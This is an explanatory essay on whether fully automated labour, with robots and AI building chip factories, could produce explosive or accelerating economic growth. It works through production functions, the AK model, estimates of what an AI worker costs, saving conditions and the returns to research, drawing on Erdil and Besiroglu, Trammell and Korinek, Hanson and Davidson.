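# Robots Building Chip Factories: Returns to Scale and Economic Growth Once Labour Is Fully Automated

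## Why a shortage of workers limits growth today

Suppose robots could build a semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, which makes chips on silicon wafers. The chips would go into data centres and run AI systems that direct more robots. Some of those robots would build the next fab, along with the power stations, machine tools and robot factories it depends on. This feedback is the chip production loop. It does not run on its own today because people do much of the work at every step, and an economy cannot manufacture more workers.

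Growth economists have asked what would happen to output if a shortage of workers no longer limited it. Their answers start from standard theory, much of it older than modern AI. This theory describes how output depends on machines, workers and knowledge, and which of these an economy can increase by investing what it produces.

### What extra machines add

A production function is a formula that gives the output to expect from a given set of inputs. The usual symbols are Y for output, K for capital (machines, buildings, computers), L for labour and A for technology, meaning knowledge of how to make things. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, use a common version:

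Y = A × L⁰·⁷ × K⁰·³

The exponents mean that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.7%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.3%.

A small economy with 100 workers, 100 machines and A fixed at 1 makes 100 units a year. If the number of workers stays at 100, adding 100 machines raises output by 23 units to 123, the next 100 machines raise it by 16 to 139, and another 100 raise it by 13 to 152. Each worker has to run more machines, so each machine stands idle for longer.

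The formula above makes a fairly generous assumption about how easily machines can replace people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, a scarce input holds back the rest. The formula sets it at exactly 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the economic models, puts today's value for capital and labour at no more than 1. The table shows the same economy with a value of 0.5.

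| Machines, with 100 workers | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 123 | 118 |
| 300 | 139 | 125 |
| 400 | 152 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 137 |

With a fixed number of workers, having ten times as many machines doubles output if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output never rises more than 43% above its starting level, however many machines the economy builds.

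Machines also wear out. If one unit of output buys one machine, the economy invests a fifth of its output, and a tenth of its machines fail each year, then with an elasticity of 1, growth stops at about 269 machines. Output is then 135 units, and the 27 units invested buy just enough machines to replace the 27 that fail. More generally, the economist Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that accumulating capital runs into diminishing returns and cannot sustain exponential growth by itself (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*).

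Income per person in the richest countries has nonetheless grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. This growth comes from better technology, particularly technology that makes each worker more effective. Trammell and Korinek explain that firms favour this kind of technology because capital builds up as output grows but labour does not, so the largest gains come from making better use of scarce labour. The same scarcity helps explain why rich economies invest so little in expansion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He argues that more factories would be of little use because there would be no workers to staff them.

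The United States could be short of as many as 157,000 skilled chip workers by 2030, enough to delay plants that companies have already announced. This projection comes from a study by the consultancy McKinsey and its partners, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). SEMI, the industry association that took part in the study, gives a range of 127,000 to 157,000. *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* (In Business Phoenix) reports that more than $390 billion of announced investment will require about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, argue that chip plants cannot run at scale without a steady supply of people trained for cleanroom work.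 Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reports that a lack of skilled tradespeople could also slow the construction of data centres despite ample funding.

These projections need some caution, because an industry association has reason to stress a shortage when the study it helped write recommends continued public money for training. A shortage in one industry is also partly a matter of pay. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about 3% of American engineering students go into chips, while most choose better-paid fields such as software. Chipmakers could hire more of them by raising wages, but every engineer who moves to a fab leaves a vacancy elsewhere, and higher pay does little to increase the total number of engineers in the economy within a few years.

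### Inputs that output can buy

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls an input "accumulable" if it grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because an economy can spend part of its output on more of them. Technology is also accumulable, though less directly, because output pays for research, which adds to knowledge.

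Economic growth used to increase the supply of workers. When food was scarce, higher output meant more food, so more children survived. That link broke in the developed countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose, a change historians call the demographic transition. Since then, higher output has made people richer and better educated but has not increased their number. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, concludes that labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. The summary acknowledges that other bottlenecks may already affect growth rates, or may appear soon after machines replace workers, and that the theory leaves out institutions.

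Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production, physical and cognitive, at a competitive cost. Labour could then be accumulated again, by manufacturing machines rather than through population growth. The definition includes cost because if a machine did a plumber's work at ten times a plumber's wage, the number of plumbers would still limit production. Trammell and Korinek add that such a machine would eventually become worth building if wages kept rising while its cost did not.

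*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats artificial labour as a separate input to production, alongside capital and human labour, because it is "labour-like in production, and capital-like in accumulation". It does the tasks of a worker, but firms acquire it as they would other equipment. Human workers also save part of their wages, and those savings help to finance investment. The paper notes that automation could shrink wages before the machines generate enough income to pay for their own expansion. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour covers the investment that continued automation requires.

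### Copying a factory and sharing a design

The case for expecting output to keep pace with the number of machines and workers rests on what economists call the replication argument. Jones illustrates it with a computer factory. To double production, build an equivalent factory across the street, give it equivalent workers and materials, and run it in the same way. The second factory should make as much as the first. If X stands for all the physical inputs together, including labour, and λ for the number of times the owner multiplies them, then:

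F(A, λX) = λY

This is called constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. In the small economy above, 200 machines with 200 workers make 200 units, while 200 machines with 100 workers made only 123. The missing workers account for the whole difference, because the same formula gives diminishing returns to machines alone and constant returns to machines and workers together. Jones treats constant returns as a benchmark, and real factories can fall short of it. A second fab also needs a site, water and electricity, and if any of these is scarce, the copy will cost more or produce less than the original.

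A is the same on both sides of the equation because the owner of the second factory has to buy new machines and hire new staff but does not have to invent the computer again. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Machines and workers are rival, but ideas are not. In Davidson's example, every factory can use the same solar panel design at once, whereas a machine or a worker can be in only one place at a time. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built his theory of growth on this difference.

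It follows that returns rise above constant once knowledge grows along with the physical inputs:

F(λA, λX) > λY

An economy has increasing returns to scale when doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. Doubling machines and workers already doubles output, so any improvement in the design raises output further, in every factory at once. If a small economy that makes 100 units doubles its machines and workers and also finds a method that raises productivity by 10%, it makes 220 units. If it doubles productivity (A) as well as machines and workers, it makes 400.

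Some economists do not accept that shared ideas lead to increasing returns. When the Kent Clark Center's *Increasing Returns* asked economists whether increasing returns are essential to technological change in a market economy, David Autor of MIT replied that patents make ideas rival. His colleague Daron Acemoglu pointed to duplication and to firms taking ideas and business from one another. Jones accepts that patents can restrict the use of an idea and that ideas can be lost, as happened with Roman concrete, but argues that any number of factories could still use an idea at once. That seems a good answer to Autor. Duplication is harder to dismiss, because two research teams that make the same discovery do twice the research without producing twice the knowledge. Non-rivalry affects what an idea is worth once someone has it, but we cannot use it to predict how much work the next idea will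 take.

In the chip production loop, a robot that builds an identical robot adds a machine and a worker but leaves A unchanged. Building more copies of the same machines therefore gives constant returns, even at enormous scale. Increasing returns require something else, such as better designs.

### Why AI in data centres is not enough

An AI system confined to a data centre could design a fab, order its equipment and write its control software, but it could not pour the foundations, lay the pipes or install the machines that print circuits onto wafers. If machines took over only the cognitive work, human manual labour would become the scarce input, and each extra AI system would add less output than the last, just as each extra machine did in the small economy.

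Estimates differ on how long that stage would last. Binder expects it to be short, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. He also notes that remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. This is weaker evidence on cost, since by his own account remote control was worth paying for only where a person could not be present. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical automation will start later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and move more slowly. It describes a sequence in which AI systems first direct human labourers and make them more productive, and robot factories that need no people come later.

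A few parts of the loop exist in early form. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn assembles AI servers for the chip designer Nvidia in Houston, Texas. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* describes a plan to run robots on those lines with an AI model from the start-up Skild AI. Reuters' *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026) reports a little more than 10 humanoid robots at Foxconn's Texas sites. These sites assemble servers from finished chips, which is very different from making the chips or building the fab.

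### Speed and acceleration

Davidson defines explosive growth, the benchmark for very fast growth, as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at roughly 3%, which is close to its recent pace. Erdil and Besiroglu's stricter definition requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster halved world output and it then rose by 40%, output would still be only 70% of its old peak.

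Explosive growth means very fast growth, so an economy growing at a steady 35% a year would qualify even though its growth rate isn't rising. Growth that keeps getting faster as output rises, known mathematically as hyperbolic growth, is a separate possibility with different causes. Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that can replicate themselves, because they have taken over production, from machines that can improve themselves, because they have taken over research.

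How fast machines could copy themselves depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment, how long construction takes, and what share of output is reinvested. A fully automated economy could, in principle, grow this way with the designs it already has. Whether growth would then speed up depends on what each round adds besides more copies, and above all on how quickly a larger population of AI workers could find better designs as the easier discoveries ran out.

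## Growth when machines copy machines at constant returns

Suppose designs stay as they are and machines do all the work. Each machine makes one unit of output a year, and one unit of output buys another machine. An economy with 100 machines that invests a fifth of its output buys 20 more in a year. If a tenth of its machines wear out each year, it starts the next year with 110 and the year after with 121. It keeps growing by 10% a year because each new machine adds labour as well as capital. The small economy with 100 human workers, which had the same rates of saving and wear, stalled at about 269 machines.

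Economists call this the AK model, after its production function:

Y = AK

K is the number of machines and A is what each produces in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a fraction d of its machines, the stock grows each year by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − d

The growth rate doesn't depend on K, so an economy with a billion machines grows at the same rate as one with a hundred. Constant returns keep the growth rate steady but don't limit how high it can be. If the economy above saved 40% of its output instead of 20%, it would grow by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

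Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In 2019, the United States produced about $20 trillion with a capital stock of about $70 trillion, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. If all that capital could run itself at no extra cost, and nothing else changed, saving a fifth of output would expand the capital stock by less than 6% a year, before accounting for wear. Explosive growth therefore requires each dollar of equipment to produce several times what it does today, in addition to an end to the shortage of workers.

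### Buying workers as well as equipment

Erdil and Besiroglu show how that could happen. They keep the constant-returns production function Y = A × L⁰·⁷ × K⁰·³ and hold technology fixed, but L now includes AI workers, which the economy can buy for c dollars each. Every year the economy divides its investment between AI workers and ordinary equipment.

Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to equipment, matching the exponents in the formula. If W is the total value of both, the economy then has 0.7W/c workers and 0.3W of equipment. Putting these into the production function gives:

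Y = A × (0.7/c)⁰·⁷ × 0.3⁰·³ × W

For a given c, everything in front of W is a constant, so this is the AK model again. To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use the American figures above with 180 million workers, which gives about 2,337. Ignoring wear, the growth rate is then:

g = 1,262 × s / c⁰·⁷

Growth exceeds 30% a year if c is at most s^(10/7) × $150,000. (They treat 30% as a continuous rate, which compounds to 35% over a year, so their test is slightly stricter than the definition of explosive growth.) They estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000. At that price, each dollar of capital, including AI workers, yields about $1.50 of output a year, so growth is about 1.5 times the saving rate. An economy that saved 20% of its output would reach the threshold. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

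An extra American worker adds about $78,000 a year to output in this model, so the first AI workers, at $15,000 each, would pay for themselves in ten weeks. Returns fall as more AI workers share the same equipment, and the 30% rate applies once there is one AI worker for every $6,400 of equipment. To reach that ratio with the equipment it already has, the United States would need about 11 billion AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million.

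Another objection is that each person would have to consume far more of the goods that already exist. Doubling both people and factories would double output without making anyone richer, but AI workers would add output without adding human consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth harder if AI fails to speed up research. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. That seems right for a long stretch of growth, though an economy cannot easily copy some of what the richest have, such as housing in desirable places.

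### What an AI worker costs

The $15,000 comes from dividing the computation a human brain performs by the computation a dollar could buy in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu take the brain's rate, 10¹⁵ operations a second, from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. They base the price of computation on the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, which cost about $30,000. They assume it runs at 40% of its top speed for three years and uses another $30,000 of energy.

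On those figures one H100 matches 1.6 brains, so the chip and energy for one worker cost $37,500 over three years, or $12,500 a year. The published $15,000, which reflects some rounding, therefore looks like the cost of running an AI worker for a year, but in the equations c is the cost of adding one to the stock. Using $37,500 would raise the required saving from 20% to 38%. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because it assumes a brain that works all 8,760 hours of the year. An employee works about 2,000, so one such system could replace about four people. Making both corrections gives roughly $9,000 per worker, so the original figure is usable only as a rough estimate.

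Uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to match the brain matters more than either correction. Carlsmith's higher-end estimate is ten times larger, which would put c at $150,000. The economy would then have to save its entire output to grow by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, at 2023 prices, explosive growth looks unlikely in that case.

Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate the cost of computation halves about every 21 months, rather than the two and a half years or so that Erdil and Besiroglu expected. Three years at 49% would cut c from $15,000 to about $4,500, assuming that energy costs fell at the same rate, and would lower the required saving to 9%. Epoch AI's range for the trend, 36% to 66% a year, implies required saving of between 7% and 10%.

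The price of AI work has fallen even faster than the price of computation. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall across several benchmarks, which it attributes to economic forces and to better hardware and algorithms. It also finds that much of the recent progress in AI came from using more expensive models. These trends cover only abilities that AI already has. A system that could do every job might be very expensive when it first appeared, so the trends don't establish what c would be at the moment of full automation.

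The $15,000 also covers only a mind, and a worker who lays pipes or moves wafers needs a body too. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of the body, but note that industrial robots for work such as spot welding cost on the order of $100,000. The table applies their formula with $30,000 added for a cheaper body.

| What each AI worker needs | Cost with 2023 chips | Saving needed for 30% growth | Cost with 2026 chips | Saving needed for 30% growth |
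|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 20% | $4,500 | 9% |
| Computing and a quarter of a body | $22,500 | 27% | $12,000 | 17% |
| Computing and a whole body | $45,000 | 43% | $34,500 | 36% |

A quarter of a body per worker is a reasonable allowance if a robot works day and night at human speed, since it then does about four 40-hour weeks of work each week. In the last row, where every worker needs its own body, cheaper chips make little difference. At $100,000 per body, the required saving would be above 75% with either generation of chips. Many AI workers would need no body, so the average number of bodies per worker depends on how much of the economy's work is physical.

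### Wear, delay and the equipment each worker needs

The figures so far leave out depreciation, but chips become obsolete within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if workers and equipment both lost 30% of their value a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. In the AK formula, half of that saving would only replace the lost value.

New equipment also takes time to build, and Erdil and Besiroglu test the effect of this delay by letting investment respond gradually to saving. With an average delay of 3.3 years, annual growth falls from 30% to about 19%. They regard this as small compared with the other uncertainties, which is fair if the question is whether growth would be far above today's 3%. The delay matters more for reaching the 30% threshold. At $15,000 per worker, an average delay of two years raises the required saving from 20% to 32%.

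A more serious weakness, in my judgement of the numbers, would be easy to miss in the algebra.

Each American worker today has about $390,000 of buildings and equipment, while each AI worker in this fast-growing economy has $6,400. The production function allows this because it sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment at 1. Having so little capital per worker is a problem even when the workers are machines, since an AI system that runs a fab still needs the fab.

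Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for this elasticity in the American economy. If we repeat their calculation with AI workers at $15,000 and an elasticity of 0.87, the required saving rises only from 20% to 25%. With an elasticity of 0.45, it rises to 58%, and it would be 39% even if AI workers were free, because the economy would spend nearly everything on equipment. These higher figures may be too pessimistic, since the $70 trillion of American capital includes houses, which AI workers do not need, and a factory built for robots could use its equipment around the clock. Even so, cheap AI workers alone cannot guarantee explosive growth, because the cost of the equipment they use matters at least as much.

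### When people or land remain scarce

Trammell and Korinek reach the AK model by a simpler route. They suppose that machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

People still produce BL, but their number is fixed while machines multiply. Output eventually grows at nearly the same rate as the stock of machines, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Machines need not be perfect substitutes for people. Investment alone can sustain growth as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people stays above 1 and machines are productive enough for investment to exceed depreciation.

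Automation might also go further in some industries than in others. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need people. If the exponent on capital in the consumer sector is 0.3, machines could multiply by 30% a year while consumption grew by only 9%. Even if the chip production loop ran at full speed, people would benefit much less than the number of factories suggested. Gross world product would grow at a rate between the two, depending on how much of the economy consisted of building more machines.

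Land raises a different difficulty because investment cannot make more of it. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. If land has an exponent of 0.05 and machines have the remaining 0.95, doubling the machines raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Growth from copying then slows very gradually. An economy that began by expanding its stock of machines at 30% a year, before subtracting wear, would still be expanding it at about 21% a year after the stock had grown a thousandfold.

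Copying alone would eventually stop in that economy, as it did in the small economy with a fixed number of workers. Better technology could keep it going. In the long run the growth rate settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the exponent on land:

g = (growth of A) / 0.05

If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. If machines had an exponent of only a third, about their present share of income, the same progress would raise output by 1.5% a year. Growth is faster under full automation because each improvement in technology lets the economy build more machines, and the extra machines face almost no diminishing returns.

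### Hanson's estimate of 2001

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early attempt to put numbers on full automation. He deliberately chose cautious assumptions about returns to scale. In his main example, the exponents on labour, computers and all other capital sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He also assumes that human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology grows by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

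Before machines can replace people, this economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. If humans keep some jobs, so that the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output still doubles in 27 months. Hanson finds that wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices, although people who owned a share of the machines could still become richer.

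His result is sometimes taken as evidence that machines which copy themselves produce very fast growth.

 

Copying contributes little to this growth, however. With diminishing returns, growth in an economy that only made more of the same machines would slow and eventually stop. The growth comes from the steep fall in computer prices, which applies to the whole workforce once computers do all the work. If computer prices stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of only 4.3% a year after full automation, which is the 1% rate of general technological progress divided by 0.23. This is the same calculation as for land, but with a much larger share of production due to inputs that investment cannot increase.

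Hanson therefore gives a reason to expect fast growth even if copying works poorly, as long as computers keep getting cheaper. The example assumes no wear or construction time and lets investors adjust every kind of capital at once. All three assumptions raise the growth rate. It also treats the price of an AI worker as the price of a computer. Robot bodies would weaken the result unless their prices fell as fast as computer prices.

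### Where the saving would come from

In the AK model, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's version of it, an economy grows faster for as long as it saves more. Where land is scarce, or in Hanson's example, extra saving speeds growth only temporarily, because the long-run rate depends on how fast technology improves and computers get cheaper. Full automation could change how much people save. Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate would rise towards A, the return on a machine, but that this can lead people to save either more or less. Income would also move from workers to owners of machines. Owners currently save a larger share of their income than workers do, which suggests that total saving would rise. But it could fall if retired people owned most of the machines and spent the income.

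During the transition, automation may also shrink the wages out of which workers help to finance it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* gives a condition for breakaway, when their savings are no longer needed. In its simplest version, the condition is:

saving from machine income ≥ upkeep + cost of automating more tasks

Machine income includes the earnings of ordinary capital and artificial labour. Upkeep covers that capital and labour, as well as the technology that makes human workers more productive.

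The paper derives no particular saving rate from this condition, and the rate required depends on machines' share of income. Suppose that ordinary capital earns 30% of output and artificial labour earns half of the rest. Machine income is then 65% of output, and if its owners save 30% of it, they can invest 19.5% of output without any saving by workers. Breakaway occurs if that is enough investment to meet the condition. It can therefore happen well before full automation, while people still do many of the tasks.

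Breakaway requires much less than explosive growth does. Once machines do every task, the condition reduces to sA ≥ d, which means only that the economy can replace what wears out. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures and 30% wear a year, saving 20% of output would meet this condition with zero growth. Growth of 30% a year would require saving 40%.

The paper also finds that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output, if it moves enough income from workers to the owners of artificial labour. This is because only the owners' saving counts towards the condition for breakaway. Adding artificial labour always increases the owners' saving, but its effect on total wages depends on how easily it replaces people. If ordinary capital earns 30% of output, total wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above about 3.3 and rise when it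 is below.

These theoretical results assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income. If people who lost their wages began to live off their investments, owners would save a smaller share of their income just as the economy came to depend on their saving. A government could offset this by taxing machine income and investing the proceeds, so the saving rate in a fully automated economy would be partly a political choice.

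## What turns fast growth into accelerating growth

A fully automated economy that only copies its machines grows at the steady rate sA − d. For growth to keep speeding up, A has to rise as the economy expands, so that each generation of machines takes less time to build the next. Economists usually attribute a rising A to research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument for explosive growth relies on that explanation.

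### When output pays for research

Their model has two equations. The first describes production:

Y = A × K^β

K stands for everything the economy can build, including AI workers and robots. The exponent β measures the returns to copying. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, but if β is 0.9, output rises by only 87%.

The second equation describes how technology improves:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

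The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, and I is spending on research. The exponent λ measures how much a bigger research budget speeds up progress; it is below 1 if extra teams partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If φ were zero, a constant budget would raise productivity by the same percentage every year.

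To find out when growth accelerates, suppose first that it is steady. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the rise in research spending exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of research, so φ times the growth of A must equal λ times the growth of I. If research takes a fixed share of output, I grows at the same rate as Y, which gives:

growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of Y

Capital also has to grow at the same rate as output, since investment is a fixed share of output too. The production function makes the growth of Y equal to the growth of A plus β times the growth of K. Putting these together:

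growth of Y = (λ/φ + β) × growth of Y

The economy can grow at a constant positive rate only if λ/φ + β equals 1. If the sum is larger, each year's growth leads to more new technology and capital than the economy needs to keep growing at the same rate, so growth accelerates. If the sum is smaller, growth slows down. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date whenever the sum exceeds 1, which is characteristic of hyperbolic growth.

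Copying contributes only β, which is at most 1 by the replication argument. Anything above 1 must come from λ/φ, the return on research. Full automation matters because it raises β. While workers are human, the economy can build only capital, so β includes only capital's exponent of about 0.3. Once the economy can build workers as well, β also includes labour's exponent of about 0.7.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

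The estimate of the return on research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. Effort rose substantially almost everywhere, while progress per researcher fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, progress per researcher halves about every 13 years.

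Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ from this work. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by 5.3% a year, which would sustain technological progress of 1.7% a year (0.32 × 5.3%). At this ratio, doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times as much research effort.

Even so, growth accelerates in the model if β exceeds 0.68, because 0.68 + 0.32 = 1. An economy in which doubling all the machines raised output by 65% would meet this condition. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.68 well below existing estimates of returns to scale, though they acknowledge that these estimates come from today's economies and may not hold in one that runs short of something else. Needing nine times the research for progress is also less of an obstacle when the researchers are machines, whose number can grow as fast as output.

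The same sum explains why growth does not accelerate now. With human workers β is about 0.3, and adding 0.32 gives 0.62.

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for accelerating growth assumes, as Bloom and colleagues do, that technology multiplies the output of all other inputs. An economy can then add machines quickly while technology improves more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu also derive a more general condition, which allows for the possibility that technology and machines have to advance in fixed proportion. If the two did, so that ten times as many factories were useless without technology ten times as good, the return on research would need to exceed 0.5, and 0.32 falls short.

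### A worked example

If β and λ are both 1, φ is 1/0.32, or about 3.1. Once technology and capital grow in balance, A rises in proportion to K^0.32, so each doubling of capital multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If we ignore wear, capital grows at the rate sA, so each doubling also multiplies capital's growth rate by about 1.25.

If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 0.80 years, the third 0.64 and the fourth 0.51. The total never passes a fixed limit:

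1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.80) = 5 years

After ten doublings, about four and a half years in, the economy has a thousand times its original capital and is doubling it every 40 days. The next ten doublings take about six months. In the equation, infinitely many more doublings occur in the three weeks after that.

Physical output cannot become infinite. Davidson replies to this objection that every model applies only within limits, and that a growth model can be informative long before it reaches them. He adds that in some models the growth rate rises without limit but output never becomes infinite. The equation here must stop holding before the five-year date, because something it leaves out, such as energy or the time it takes to pour concrete, will limit growth first. The date is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so it isn't a forecast. If the first doubling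 took five years instead of one, the equation would diverge after 25 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, again with a first doubling of one year.

| β | λ/φ + β | Change in growth rate per doubling of capital | Time for ten doublings | Equation diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | +25% | 4.5 years | after 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | +9% | 7 years | after 12.5 years |
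| 0.68 | 1.00 | none | 10 years | never |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | −5% | 13 years | never |

With β at 0.6, some output still goes to research and technology still improves, but too little to offset diminishing returns to capital. Each doubling takes about 6% longer than the one before. Scarce land or other inputs that investment cannot increase would lower β.

The example also assumes that research has already caught up with capital. Suppose instead that technology initially improves by 1.7% a year and that research keeps a fixed share of output. The first doubling of capital then raises the growth rate by only about 2%. The effect first exceeds 20% at the seventh doubling, and the equation diverges after nearly eight years. So even if the model is right, growth might look steady for the first several doublings. An economy could shorten this phase by moving a large share of its AI workers into research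 at the start.

### The long acceleration before 1880

Davidson argues that this loop also operated in the past, with people instead of machines. In the data he uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred. He attributes the acceleration to better ideas raising output, higher output feeding more people, and more people having more ideas. Labour, capital and technology all grew in response to output, and together they gave increasing returns.

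The demographic transition broke this loop, because higher output no longer led to more potential inventors. Davidson thinks that rising numbers of researchers best explain the steady growth in incomes since then. As population growth slows, he expects income growth to slow too, unless AI workers replace people in the loop.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve of this kind to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve reaches infinity in 2047, and a fuller version of the model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson does not accept these dates as forecasts, because the model assumes that population still responds to output.

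It is also unclear how well the loop explains past growth. Davidson supports it with work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as expected if more people produce more ideas. Five regions are a small sample, though, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth put more weight on a single break around the Industrial Revolution, and growth in that period was faster than Roodman's model would have predicted. Economic data for ancient times are too uncertain to settle the question.

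Acceleration may instead have ended because research became harder, in which case AI workers might not restart it. Davidson found this less likely. In several growth models, output would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to respond to output, even with research becoming as difficult as it did. This evidence comes from models rather than history, but it shows that growth can accelerate even when research is as difficult as measured.

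Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He gives a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Erdil and Besiroglu describe his estimate as 30%, conditional on advanced AI, but in Davidson's text the 30% is the chance of the AI arriving. His estimate of more than one third is therefore the one comparable to theirs. They judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work, by which they mean a probability between 33% and 66%. Neither estimate requires growth to accelerate.

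The experts in the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. But the survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about what would follow full automation.

### Learning from production

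Products also tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain practice. An experience curve describes how far a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. *The Industrial Explosion*, the Forethought research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses these curves to estimate how quickly the growth of a robot population would accelerate.

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. If it takes a certain number of doublings in production to halve the cost of a robot, it therefore takes the same number of doublings in robots to double their growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy estimate of this number for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that one doubling is enough, but it does not publish its raw data. The pair therefore collected figures from other sectors, mostly from a 2013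 study by Nagy and colleagues and from Bloom and colleagues.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | What has to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Production |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research effort |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research effort |
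| Moore's law | 0.2 | Research effort |

From these they estimate that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year, which is roughly their tentative guess, the equation diverges after 2 years with one doubling, 4.8 years with three (the figure for the whole economy), and 7.7 years with five.

That last result is almost the same as in the worked example, but it adds no independent support, because the figure of 3 is approximately 1 divided by 0.32 and both numbers come from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson and Hadshar's own version of the table also labels every row as production, although Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. The difference matters for Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, density doubled about 21 times while the research effort behind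 it rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That is about 0.2 doublings of research effort for each doubling of density. This return on research is about 15 times the figure for the whole economy, but it does not measure how many more chips a company has to make before their cost halves.

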